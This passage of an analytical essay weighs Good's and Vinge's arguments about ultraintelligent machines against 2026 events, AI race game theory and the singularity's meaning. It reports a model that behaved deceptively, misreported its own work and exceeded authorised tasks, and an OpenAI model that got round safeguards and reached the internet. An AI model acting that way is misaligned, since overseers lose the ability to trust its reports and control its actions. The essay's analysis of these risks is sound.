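Researchers have begun to test something close to Good's hope. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner described AI agents that proposed training methods and data to reduce ten kinds of failure in AI models. These included deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and jailbreaks, in which a prompt gets a model to break its own rules. The agents had to make the models safer while largely preserving their general abilities.

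According to Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, its model Claude found remedies for all ten. The best also worked on tests the researchers had held back, and on models up to 4.7 times larger than those Claude had worked with. For deception, Claude closed 85% of the gap between the starting score and a perfect one, while human researchers closed 20%. If a model had started at 60 out of 100, for example, Claude's remedy would raise its score to 94 and the human researchers' remedy would raise it to 68.

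Also in 2026, Zhang, Sleight and Benton's *A3* presented an agent that reduced sycophancy, political bias and one type of jailbreak with very little human help. In *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic asked whether its language models could "be used to help align themselves", which is almost what Good had requested sixty years earlier.

These results support him where people can check the machine's advice. Public benchmarks already measured the ten failures, so *e* in the earlier calculation was fairly small and nobody had to trust Claude's claims without checking them. Good's machine would also be advising people about itself, and might have a stake in the answer. If people could not measure a failure, the agents would have no score to improve and people could not easily tell a good remedy from a bad one.

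One experiment comes closer to the situation Good described. Anthropic's researchers had AI agents work on how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision, and the agents did better than human researchers. The weak model stands in for people, and the strong one for a machine that has surpassed them. But the comparison is limited because the researchers could still judge the strong model's answers themselves, which they often could not do with a real ultraintelligent machine.

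Another case from 2026 is less encouraging for Good. In September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor in internal tests and sometimes did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. Yet OpenAI had made it less likely to give up on hard tasks, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*.

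The false reports are a more serious problem for the proviso than the overstepping. Good needed a machine that would tell people the truth about how to control it, and a model that misreports work it has just finished would be a poor adviser. A model that has learned to push through obstacles may overstep without any hostile goal, because it can mistake a prohibition for an obstacle it should get past.

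The case also gives Vinge some support. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said there was a trade-off in "anything regarding safety and alignment", which resembles Vinge's claim that safe rules reduce ability. But OpenAI held back the more capable model, whereas Vinge would have expected competition to favour it. This was one company's decision about one model, and a change between two successive models cannot establish that obedience generally falls as ability rises. Claude's remedies reduced deception without making the models less capable.

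In both cases people could still measure how the systems behaved. OpenAI caught the failures before release, much as Agar would have predicted. With a far more capable machine, a perfect score could mean it was docile or had recognised the test. Good results on weaker systems therefore justify some confidence in the methods, but they cannot give a failure rate for a machine that nobody can check. Bad results are a little more informative, because if developers cannot reliably keep a present system within its authorised scope, they have little reason to expect the same methods to work on a much stronger one.

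Good's plan might work better if people asked for the advice earlier, from machines that know less but whose answers people can still test. They could then use the methods that pass to control a slightly stronger machine. Each step would have to be small enough for the old methods to keep working while people checked the new ones. There may be time for many such steps if the self-improvement loop takes decades, as some of Cunningham and colleagues' figures allow, but there would be hardly any time if it takes the day or two that Vinge imagined.

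## Competition and the claim that the machine cannot be prevented

Building stronger machines in small, tested steps requires builders who are willing to go slowly, and Vinge did not expect there to be any. He wrote that if the Singularity can happen, it will, and that progress towards it would continue even if every government understood the threat and was "in deadly fear of it". He argued that every advance in automation brings such a compelling economic, military or "even artistic" advantage that a law against these advances "merely assures that someone else will get them first".

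Good had also thought about rivalry. In 1962 he saw it as a danger, which he expected to disappear when the American and Soviet machines merged. For Vinge, rivalry was the reason there would be a machine at all. He called the Singularity "an inevitable consequence of the humans' natural competitiveness" and of what technology makes possible. As an example of a law against thinking machines he cited Frank Herbert's novel *Dune*. (In the novel the ban has lasted about ten thousand years, so it does not help his case much.)

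If the competition premise is true, it is pointless to ask whether people should build the machine. Vinge asked in his abstract whether people could avoid such progress and, if not, whether they could guide events so that they would survive. He answered the first question in a paragraph and spent much of the talk on the second.

Vinge's premise also changes the comparison of risks behind Good's rescue claim. If somebody is going to build the machine anyway, a country can't choose a world without it and can only compare its own machine with a rival's. Suppose a careful country's machine has a 30% chance of ending in catastrophe and a careless country's has a 50% chance. The careful country should then build first, provided that its success would stop the other machine or make it safer. A 30% risk is terrible, but it is the lowest available. This is a new argument for building early, and it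 works even if the world has no other problem that needs a machine to solve it.

### Two countries and the machine

A small table shows how rivalry could produce a machine that neither side wants. Two countries each decide whether to build it or hold back, and whoever builds it keeps control of the result. The scores are invented, and higher is better.

| | The other country holds back | The other country builds |
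|---|---|---|
| A country holds back | 3 | 1 |
| A country builds | 4 | 2 |

Each country scores one point more by building, whatever the other does. So both build and get 2 each, although they would have got 3 each by holding back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. If a law stops only one country from building, its score falls from 2 to 1 and its rival's rises from 2 to 4. This fits Vinge's argument that a ban only ensures that someone else gets there first.

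But Vinge also thought nobody would control the machine, in which case the builder does not get 4. If any machine ruins everyone, both countries score 0 whenever either one builds. A country that holds back then scores 3 if the other does too and 0 otherwise, while a country that builds always scores 0. Holding back is never worse, so a government that believed Vinge about control would have no reason to race.

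Vinge's two premises therefore give governments opposing motives, since fear of a rival's machine is a reason to build one and fear of the machine itself is a reason not to. The "deadly fear" in his argument must be mostly fear of the machine itself, because a government that feared only its rivals would not see its own machine as a threat.

Real governments would be less certain than this. The next table varies the chance that building ruins everyone. For simplicity, it assumes that if both countries build, either both machines are safe or neither is.

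| Chance of ruin if anyone builds | Both hold back | Build alone | Hold back while the other builds | Both build |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| 10% | 3 | 3.6 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| 40% | 3 | 2.4 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| 100% | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Once the chance of ruin is above 25%, a country does better to hold back if its rival does. But unless ruin is certain, it still does better to build if its rival builds. At 40%, for example, it should hold back only if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to do the same. At 30% it would have to be about 78% sure. (If the two machines could fail separately, a second project would add to the danger, and with a risk above 50% a country should hold back even if its rival was building.)

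Frightened governments could therefore still race, which supports a weaker form of Vinge's claim. But they would race because they didn't trust each other, and they can do something about that. In the prisoner's dilemma, each country gains by cheating, so an agreement needs punishments. At a 40% risk, neither country wants to cheat as long as the other keeps its word, so reliable inspections might be enough to maintain an agreement.

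### Why nobody may notice the decision

The tables assume that both countries agree about the risk. If one government puts it at 5% and the other at 40%, the confident one builds, and the fearful one then has a reason to follow. With more potential builders, it is more likely that at least one is confident. If ten governments or companies each have an independent 90% chance of holding back, the chance that they all do is about 35%. This makes Vinge's premise more plausible in a world where some governments are not afraid, but it doesn't justify his strongest claim, that progress would continue even if every government were.

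Vinge's phrase "every advance in automation" suggests the best repair to the argument. People who make such advances are deciding whether to make the next system a little better, which usually gives them an advantage, and hardly any of them are deciding whether to bring about the Singularity. Vinge expected the event that set off the Singularity to surprise even the researchers responsible, and he imagined them protesting that they "were just tweaking some parameters".

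Suppose a hundred such advances lie ahead and each has a 1% chance of ending human control. A government might well accept a 1% risk for a large military or commercial gain. If it accepts that risk every time, the chance that humans are still in control after all hundred is only about 37%. The incentives make this worse, because the gain from each advance goes mostly to its owner, while everyone shares the loss.

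This is a good argument, but it assumes that governments are fairly relaxed. A government in deadly fear that knew it couldn't tell which advance would be fatal would want to stop long before reaching it. The revised premise is that mildly worried governments will drift into building the machine. That is easier to believe than what Vinge wrote, and it leaves open the possibility that a bad enough fright would stop them.

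### Good's later warnings

Good came to accept something very like Vinge's premise, but it took him more than thirty years. In a 1970 paper he was still hopeful. He stressed both the promise and the dangers of the ultraintelligent machine, and suggested starting an association to deal with the dangers, which would have been pointless if nothing could be done about them. He also mentioned a proposal for "press-button peace", based on computerized international cooperation. Governments would still have to agree to cooperate, but he evidently thought they might.

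In 1982 Good turned to ethical machines. Cooperation between governments would not ensure that machines were ethical, because people in a peaceful world could still build one that behaved badly. A machine with sound ethics would make rivalry less dangerous, since it would matter less who owned it.

By 1998 he had given up hope of prevention. That year the IEEE Computer Society gave him its Computer Pioneer Award and asked him for a biography, which he wrote in the third person. These are the notes in which he suspected that "survival" should give way to "extinction", and in the passage that Barrat prints he gave his reason: "because of international competition, we cannot prevent the machines from taking over." He added, of himself, "He thinks we are lemmings." (With the one word changed, his opening sentence of 1965 literally makes the machine a requirement for human extinction, which would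 be rather good news. He obviously meant that the machine would cause it.)

The evidence for this change of mind comes through Good's assistant, Leslie Pendleton, and Barrat. Pendleton told Barrat that Good had changed his view of the intelligence explosion, and a few days later she found the biography among Good's papers and gave Barrat a copy. Barrat thinks she was probably the only person who knew it existed. The IEEE Computer Society profile of Good confirms the award but contains no remark about extinction. It also gives his birth year as 1916, while Barrat gives 1915, so Barrat's details call for a little caution. Still, he is much less likely to have got a long quotation wrong than a date, and the quotation agrees with what Pendleton had already told him.

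Good's argument closely resembles the one in Vinge's talk, which had been in print for five years. But neither the note nor Barrat's account of it contains evidence that Good had read Vinge. He could have reached the idea on his own, since he had worried about rival American and Soviet machines in 1962. His version is also narrower, because he blamed competition between nations, whereas Vinge thought that businesses and even artists would push in the same direction.

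Good thought in 1965, at the height of the Cold War, that people needed the machine to survive. By 1998 he thought international competition would make it fatal, even though the Soviet Union was gone. Rivalry had fallen since 1965, so an increase in rivalry can't explain the change. He may have stopped believing that machines built by rivals would merge, or that they would stay docile if they did, but he gave no reason in the passage that Barrat prints.

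### Weapons that governments gave up

When Vinge spoke at the end of March 1993, governments were giving up weapons at an unusual rate. More than a hundred had signed a convention against chemical weapons that January. Six days before his talk, the South African president F. W. de Klerk announced that his country had built six atomic bombs and then dismantled them. These cases show that governments sometimes give up a military advantage, even a compelling one.

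South Africa, however, gave up a weapon that other countries already had, while Vinge's claim was about whether anyone would build the machine at all. The making of the atomic bomb is a closer comparison. The United States started its project largely from fear that Germany would build a bomb first. By late 1944 Allied investigators had found that the Germans were nowhere near a bomb, and the Americans finished theirs anyway. So the belief that "someone else will get them first" can lead a country to build a weapon even when the belief is false and its rival has hardly started.

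The ban on biological weapons supports Vinge in a different way. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention and then secretly ran an enormous weapons programme, which put the countries that obeyed at a disadvantage, as Vinge would have predicted. The disadvantage mattered little, because germs are hard to aim and a country with nuclear weapons has little use for them. A country that secretly built a machine better than people at everything would have a much more useful advantage.

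Restraint has also mostly held on the biological route, one of Vinge's four routes to superhuman intelligence. Many countries forbid doctors to edit the genes of embryos that will become children. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had done it. A Chinese court sent him to prison, and no race to do the same followed. But the competitive pressure is weak, because anyone who used gene editing to produce more intelligent engineers would have to wait twenty years for them to grow up.

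The bans that have worked best cover things that earn their owners little and that outsiders can check, but advanced AI earns a great deal. The treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons got round a similar problem by letting countries keep their nuclear power stations, and governments could likewise ban only the most capable AI. In 2023 OpenAI's leaders made the nuclear comparison in *Governance of superintelligence*, which names nuclear energy and synthetic biology as earlier technologies that called for caution in advance. They wanted an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to AI Business' *OpenAI Founders Warn AI ‘Superintelligence’ is Like Nuclear Power*. But they were hardly proposing a ban. The Independent headlined its report on the same post *ChatGPT creator says AI ‘superintelligence’ is impossible to stop*.

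Nuclear inspectors can count uranium and plutonium. The nearest equivalent for AI is chips, since the largest models need huge numbers of them in one place. But researchers keep finding ways to train an equally good model with less computing power. If efficiency triples every year, as Cunningham and colleagues assume, a model that needs 100,000 chips today will need only about 1,200 in four years. A limit on chips would therefore have to get stricter every year to prevent the same model, and inspectors would find the smaller numbers of chips much harder to spot. Any agreement between governments on inspections will be easier to reach early.

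### The pauses of 2026

In 2026, two companies near the front chose to slow down, contrary to what Vinge's argument would suggest. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that OpenAI delayed the training of its most powerful models in September, after one of them got round its safeguards and reached the internet without permission. The same month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), called on the whole industry in *We Must Pace the Frontier* to improve its models more slowly.

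Amodei had two main reasons. AI had been speeding up AI research considerably since about the summer, and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company with an employee's access, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of development, and that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic could start only the first on its own. He called some kinds of agreement between companies "legally challenging", presumably because competition law restricts deals in which rivals hold back their products. If so, competition law is part of what makes this race hard to slow.

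Amodei also linked to a letter from AI company employees who wanted the industry to pace itself. Vinge considered the advantage that automation gives its owner, but he left such employees out of his argument. Companies also compete for staff, who can prefer a careful employer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices had attracted them. Other companies, he writes, then become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top" and admits that it works best for a company in the lead, and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic therefore draws its rivals into two races, one towards better practices and one towards superintelligence. That seems right,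 and the race towards better practices is worth having only if they improve faster than the danger grows.

On 30 November, eleven days after its shares began trading, Anthropic said it had postponed the main training of its next model from November to January at the earliest. In the meantime, it moved staff to security and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also promised not to use any new frontier model for research on more capable models for the first 14 days after training it. Amodei wants a law that would make every leading company wait 60 to 90 days.

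These waits would slow research less than they appear to, because the company can keep using its previous model. If the new model makes research 20% faster than the old one did, a 14-day wait delays research by a little over two days, and a 90-day wait delays it by 15. If the new model doubled the speed, the delays would be 7 and 45 days. Doubling the speed would be a lot for a single model, since METR found that all the help from AI combined made Anthropic's models improve nearly twice as fast, according to The Straits Times.

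Amodei's critics thought the promise was tiny. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, had already compared the September plan to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 km/h to 50 when the driver should stop. After seeing the 14 days, he changed the 50 to 85. For the sake of argument, he assumes six more generations of Claude models once full self-improvement takes off. Over those generations, even the 90-day wait would add only three months if each model made research 20% faster, and nine months if each doubled the speed. In September, Amodei had thought that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. His proposed law would let an agency lengthen the wait, and the agency would probably have to do so to gain that much time.

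Outsiders also have trouble checking a pause. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post by Tech Trenches, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for the training run or will see the new one. The author still believes that Anthropic moved something, because the company had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. As in the two-country table, a rival that can't check whether Anthropic has held back has less reason to hold back itself. Evaluators inside the companies are meant to solve this problem, and in October Anthropic agreed to have METR assess its models and safety practices.

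Amodei wrote in October, as quoted by Tech Trenches, that Anthropic had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding back its Mythos model from February to June. Anthropic also warned investors that safety measures could slow it down relative to its competitors. Yet its shares rose by about 7% on the morning of the November announcement. A stock index was adding the company that day, which forces some funds to buy, so the rise doesn't show that investors liked the delay, though they didn't obviously punish it either.

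Meanwhile, companies kept releasing models. thezvi's *AI #196* records that by late November OpenAI had released Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2 and Google had released Gemini Neon. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), Anthropic had released two new models ten days before its shares went on sale, and smaller-scale research continued during its delay. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei does not think voluntary restraint is enough, because one company that refused could endanger everyone. Vinge agrees with him on this, but Amodei concludes that governments should pass laws, while Vinge concludes that laws would fail.

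The events of 2026 therefore count against the strongest form of the competition premise. Leading companies slowed down when they were worried, and one did so without being forced to by an accident. But the pauses were short and partial, as one would expect if a weaker form of the premise were true. A company with a lead of several months can give up a few weeks, but if it stops for a year, it may no longer be able to set an example.

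### Washington and Beijing

Events in 2026 did not test Vinge's claim about governments in deadly fear, because the most important governments were not afraid enough. President Trump said the technology was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements", and he opposed "anything to control or stifle" it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. (SI, for superintelligence, is his administration's name for AI.) The White House accord of September asked companies for steps similar to those Amodei had proposed, including outside evaluators, but it was voluntary. Some politicians were much more worried. After Meta's chief AI officer published a warning about losing control, Representative Yassamin Ansari called on Congress to urgently pause advanced AI development and to ban artificial superintelligence.

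Amodei's own argument depends on China. He calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". This is close to Vinge's premise, but adds a preference about who wins. Amodei also writes that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. The two statements are consistent. If careful builders can make the risk very small, as he believes, then his country is near the top of the second table, where it does better to build. If any machine would ruin everyone, his country is in the bottom row, where it makes no difference who builds one first.

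On the same day, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman went a little further in *People must remain in control of the future*, arguing for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Both men had signed the 2023 post whose message The Independent summed up as "impossible to stop". A limit of this kind would forbid Good's ultraintelligent machine. Altman and Brockman still think it imperative to keep building smarter AI, and they say countries have a growing stake in the most capable systems. If only American companies observed the limit, others would be left to build the most capable machine.

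Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, draws the opposite conclusion from the same rivalry. Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, and that the American lead over China is much shorter than that, so the United States could not make the risk small by slowing down alone. He wants it to pause as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a slowdown in both countries. If China were determined to race anyway, he would have the United States resume, as slowly as it could without losing. This is the right policy for the 40% row of the table, where each country should hold back if the other will, because the pause gives the other side a reason to believe that holding back is safe.

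It is hard to tell whether China would agree. In September the United States and China arranged a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that was to meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). When Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi said that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control, according to the Chinese state news agency, as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that AI makes. He also said that the United States would restrict sales of advanced chips to China.

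An agreement about military decisions limits how armies use AI but leaves both countries free to build a more capable machine. It also does not appear in any written statement from the talks, as VOA notes, so inspectors would have nothing to check. Still, the leaders of both countries have now said they want humans to stay in control, and governments that wanted this badly enough would have a reason to accept inspections.

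## What the end of the human era means

Governments that want humans to stay in control are trying to prevent something that Vinge never defined exactly. He announced in 1993 that "the human era" would end, and his writings support at least four readings of the phrase:

- Humans stop being the most capable minds on Earth.
- Nobody can predict or understand what happens next.
- Humans die out.
- Minds change so much that "human" no longer describes them.

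These claims are largely independent. Machines could surpass people and still leave them comfortable forever, and a nuclear war that everyone saw coming could wipe people out. The self-improvement loop is enough to establish that machines would surpass humans, but each of the other claims depends on further assumptions.

### Second place

Vinge gave the most modest reading in a 1995 interview with *Wired* magazine. In the extract in the Elon/Pew Predictions Database, he calls his vision "very narrow". He says that if people ever make machines as smart as themselves, someone will soon make machines smarter than any human: "And that's it. That's the end of the human era". He thought the closest comparison was the rise of humans among the animals.

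If machines can keep designing better machines, that is enough to end humans' time as the most capable beings, whatever the machines want and however they treat people. But the most capable beings do not necessarily dominate. The physicist Michael Nielsen made this objection in 1998, when the economist Robin Hanson collected thirteen commentaries on the Singularity and Vinge answered them. Nielsen pointed out that humans far surpass bacteria but do not dominate them. Vinge liked the comparison, and thought one could argue that bacteria still rule. He suggested that superhuman minds might share the Earth with people, who might take them for just another force of nature, or that they might prefer the surface of a neutron star, where data could move faster. Unfortunately, he added, there might still be "second and third rate superhumans stuck in our domains".

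Damien Sullivan, another of the commentators, thought organisations had already surpassed people. In an email debate between Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), he repeated a claim that a company can build a Boeing 747, although no one person can fully understand it. The company's chief executive is human, but bases decisions on more information than any human could process. By this standard, the human era may already have ended without most people noticing. Unlike companies, which are made up of people, Vinge's machines might not need them.

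Vinge wrote in 1993 that humankind would leave centre stage, but he was troubled most by the way the Singularity "contradicts some of our most deeply held notions of being".

### How the future became unknowable

The idea that people cannot see past a certain point did not originally involve intelligent machines. In *John von Neumann*, an obituary of his friend, Ulam (1958) recalled their conversation about accelerating technology, which seemed to be leading to a point beyond which "human affairs, as we know them, could not continue". Just before this, Ulam quoted von Neumann's worry that people might lose their curiosity about science and that "entirely different things may occupy the human mind in the future". That worry assumes people will still exist but have different interests. The conversation, as Ulam reported it, involved neither superhuman minds nor extinction. Ulam also left unclear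 which of them used the word "singularity".

He called it an "essential singularity", a technical term in mathematics. Near an essential singularity, a function behaves much more wildly than 1/x, which simply grows without limit as x approaches zero from above. An example is e^(1/z), where z can be any complex number except zero. Inside any circle around zero, however small, the function takes every value except zero, so one can infer almost nothing about the result from knowing that z is close to zero.

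Ulam may have used "essential singularity" loosely, but the term fits another remark in the obituary, where he described von Neumann's forecasts as "a sort of analytic continuation" of history. Mathematicians use analytic continuation to extend a function beyond the region where they first defined it, and it cannot give the function a value at an essential singularity. Von Neumann's forecasts could also fail without a singularity. According to Ulam, most of his guesses about the Second World War were amazingly good, but von Neumann also thought another calamity was extremely likely almost immediately afterwards.

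Vinge began using the term "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982 and published the idea in *Omni* in January 1983. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* reprints the main lines. When people create intelligences greater than their own, he wrote, history will reach a transition "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". According to general relativity, matter at the centre of a black hole reaches infinite density. Most physicists take this to mean that the theory fails there, and hope that a better one will replace it. In 1998, Vinge explained that he had this kind of failure in mind, where a simple, smooth model breaks down and people need a more complicated description, and that he had never meant that anything would become infinite. This claim is much milder than the one in *Omni*, because it allows that people could still describe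 what follows the transition.

Vinge explained in 2001 that he expected the old models to fail because the new ideas would no longer come from people, which would make the future "in some sense unknowable". His idea goes further than von Neumann's in this respect. People can usually understand a human invention once someone explains it, even if they could never have predicted it, but they might not be able to follow an explanation from a mind much better than theirs.

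Science fiction writers reached what Vinge called an "opaque wall" early because it is hard to write a convincing character who is far cleverer than the author. Vinge expected other artists to have similar trouble, and he had heard comic-book writers worry about how to create spectacular effects once technology could make anything visible commonplace.

Good had also called the change unimaginable, but he didn't conclude that it would be bad. He was right, because not knowing an outcome is no evidence that it will be bad. Not knowing is more worrying if people can live only under narrow conditions and the new minds choose conditions without regard to people's needs, but that argument adds an assumption about what the new minds want.

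### The fast dog

How well people could understand the new minds depends on whether those minds are human-like but faster, which Vinge called "weak superhumanity", or better in kind, which he called "strong superhumanity". To show the difference, he imagined running a dog's mind at very high speed and asked whether "a thousand years of doggy living" would add up to any human insight. At a million times normal speed, the figure he used for a fast human mind, the thousand years would take about nine hours, but the dog would presumably still have no human insight.

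A weakly superhuman mind would be formidable but not very mysterious, because it would think much as people do and they could follow its reasoning afterwards at their own pace. Vinge expected such a mind to burn out within a few weeks of outside time, or tens of thousands of years of thought at a million times normal speed. In the 1998 debate, he wrote that the most conservative form of uploading (copying a human mind into a computer) would produce only weak superhumanity. The uploaded people would seem superhuman to everyone else but would be no greater within themselves.

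The future could therefore become unintelligible mainly because of strong superhumanity, which Vinge found hard to describe precisely. His example of the dog shows that speed cannot overcome every limitation, but it does not show that people have a limitation of the same kind. Hanson thought that any creature with human-level cognition could understand higher levels at least in a general way, though perhaps slowly. People, unlike dogs, can study minds, including minds quite different from their own.

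Vinge's intuition was still that superhumans would be unknowable, but he admitted that he had no "killer argument" against the opposing view. He also increasingly found a more level-headed picture plausible, in which the self-aware part of a superhuman is no deeper than a person's but has extraordinarily good intuition because of the mental processes beneath it. People already depend on mental processes that they cannot observe, so they can imagine being such a creature fairly easily.

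The dog example also leaves out research. Vinge conceded that a fast dog might do better if someone had cleverly rewired its mind. A fast dog would never work out how to rewire itself, but fast human minds could put thousands of years of thought into the problem in a few days. Weak superhumanity might therefore lead to the strong kind, though perhaps not easily. Vinge reported that another commentator, Max More, considered superintelligence a much more remote possibility than human-level AI.

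### Extinction and the case Vinge feared more

Vinge wrote very little about extinction in 1993. After arguing that nobody could prevent or confine the Singularity, he asked how bad the new era could be and answered "pretty bad", adding that "the physical extinction of the human race is one possibility." He gave no probability and did not describe how it would happen. He added only Drexler's remark about nanotechnology, that governments with such powerful tools might decide they no longer needed citizens. The danger in that remark comes from governments, and the technology need not be intelligent.

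People would die out only if the new minds wanted something that conflicted with human survival, or did not care about it, and nobody could stop them. Bostrom later supplied a premise of this kind when he argued that machines with very different goals would seek the same resources, but Vinge's talk contains no such argument.

In 1998, Vinge described more concretely how humans might go extinct. He imagined two countries with military projects, both convinced that the first to reach superhuman intelligence would win for good. Each would spy on the other with better and better technology until, in the final hours of the race, both took huge risks. He thought this "might be a real extinction event". People would be partly to blame, because they would have had no time to be careful.

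He feared that people would destroy themselves without superhuman machines, and he thought that self-destruction might also explain why astronomers see no sign of other civilisations, a puzzle known as Fermi's paradox. He considered this a better explanation than the Singularity but did not say why. Perhaps he thought that astronomers might still be able to see machines that had replaced their makers.

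In the 1993 talk, Vinge said that extinction might not be the scariest possibility. He expected the new world to have plenty of uses for minds of about human ability. Some might control devices, and others might handle the lower functions of much larger minds. He thought a strongly superhuman mind would probably be a society of smaller ones, an idea he took from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky. Some of the smaller minds might only process signals, and would be "more like whales than humans". Others might be very like people, but so single-minded that today they would be in a mental hospital. Even if none of them were flesh and blood, they might be the closest thing to humans left.

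Vinge did not explain why this would be worse than extinction. Presumably it is because the dead do not suffer, while a self-aware component might suffer for as long as the larger mind kept it running. If so, the scenario requires components that can suffer and a superhuman designer that finds human-like minds the best parts for the job. The second condition seems doubtful for signal processing, which a cheap chip can do without awareness, but more plausible for work that requires judgement. Even then, the designer might prefer a worker that enjoyed the work, and it is unclear whether that would make the arrangement acceptable or only harder to object to.

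### The best case

Vinge then asked what people should want if they could tailor the Singularity. He answered that humans would become their own successors, and that knowing their roots would temper any injustice. The new minds would be kind to anyone who chose to stay unaltered, and might even give them "the appearance of being masters of godlike slaves". Because this would be only an appearance, these people would have lost control without knowing it. People could perhaps live as long as the universe lasted.

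Even this worried Vinge, who argued that nobody could live for ever without growing, because within a few millennia an unchanging mind would resemble "a repeating tape loop". Exact repetition could take far longer. A memory of only 100 bits has about 1.3 × 10³⁰ possible states, and a machine going through a billion per second would need about 40 trillion years to visit them all. A human brain has vastly more states. So Vinge must have meant a person who runs out of thoughts that seem new, or who forgets old ones and has them again. That could easily happen within a few thousand years.

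Vinge thought a mind would have to keep growing to live indefinitely. But a mind that grows for long enough becomes very different from the one that started, and he wondered what fellow-feeling it could have for its original self. In 1998, he wrote that he could imagine living for a thousand years, or even ten thousand, but that to live for a million or a billion he would have to become something much greater. He did not object to this. The human era could therefore end without anybody dying, if everyone gradually became something else.

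### Minds that copy, merge and split

Vinge considered the change in minds the deepest. He expected strongly superhuman minds to communicate at variable bandwidth, adjusting how much information they exchanged each second, far beyond the limits of speech and writing. They could also copy parts of themselves and merge with one another, and a self could grow or shrink to suit the problem at hand.

Bandwidth helps determine where one mind ends and another begins. Most of what people think never reaches anyone else, so two people in conversation remain separate minds. The two halves of a brain exchange far more, through a bundle of nerve fibres, and normally count as one person. When surgeons cut that bundle to treat severe epilepsy, each half may have information the other lacks, and occasionally one hand works against the other. Vinge suggested that a future ethics might use the bandwidth of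 a connection to distinguish self from others.

Some people in the 1998 debate preferred to call the Singularity a horizon, because people who improved along with the technology would see further and the limit of their foresight would always stay ahead of them. Vinge agreed that someone who became superhuman would see it that way, but thought "horizon" implied that the same person made the whole journey. He compared the change to a four-cell embryo becoming a child. That change seemed to him too large to call the child simply an enhanced embryo, though one could argue that it is.

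In 1993, Vinge concluded that the new era would be too different to fit "the classical frame of good and evil", which assumes isolated minds that do not change. Minds that can be copied or merged would raise problems for ordinary morality. If a thousand copies of a person exist and someone deletes one that is an hour old, it is hard to say whether this is murder or the loss of an hour's memory. If a mind that has committed a crime merges with one that has not, a court could not punish only the guilty half.

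These puzzles affect rules that depend on counting people and keeping track of them. Suffering is bad even when we can't do either, so a copied mind's pain still matters. Vinge evidently agreed, since he could hardly have called his component case scary otherwise. He noticed that the merged future resembled that case from one angle, but from another fitted our happiest dreams, in which people truly know one another. Human-sized minds are parts of larger ones in both futures, so the difference presumably lies in whether they chose to join and whether they can leave.

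Vinge was more hopeful three years later, in an essay for a British science fiction convention that he attached to his 1998 replies. He wrote that people feared the new era because they reasoned from how humans treat animals. He had made the same comparison in 1993, but he now thought bacteria and business corporations were better models. Very different types of bacteria exchange genes, so a solution that one type finds may survive even if that type does badly. When a company fails, few of its people die, and what they know can be used elsewhere. In the same way, vast minds might form to work on a hard problem and then break up into "smaller souls", perhaps of human size, for other work. He thought such a world would still be frightening but "need not be a cruel world".

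The comparison with companies is more comforting than the one with bacteria, which die in enormous numbers while their genes last. Vinge wrote in 1993 that knowledge, memory and thought "need never be lost", but people who want to go on living may not be satisfied if only their knowledge survives.

### The Meta-Golden Rule

Vinge saw a hint of the ethics that might apply to such minds in the Meta-Golden Rule, which he credited to Good: "Treat your inferiors as you would be treated by your superiors." The attribution is shaky, because Vinge only recalled hearing of the rule in the 1960s and could not find the source. He asked readers for help in his list of references, having found only related writing on "metalaw", about how people should behave towards extraterrestrials. The rule does suit Good, given his question about dismantling obsolete machines.

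Vinge reported that most of his friends did not believe in the rule, because its game-theoretic payoff is so hard to explain. Following the ordinary golden rule often benefits you because the people you treat well can return the favour. Your inferiors may have little to offer in return, and your superiors have no obvious reason to reward you for being kind to somebody else.

Kindness could benefit a machine if its superiors judge others by how they treat those below them. Suppose kindness uses 1% of a machine's resources, and a hostile superior would take everything it has. If its kindness would persuade such a superior to spare it, the machine should be kind whenever it thinks the chance of meeting one is above 1%. But the superior would have to know how the machine had behaved and care about it. A machine that was sure it had no superiors would not have this reason to be kind.

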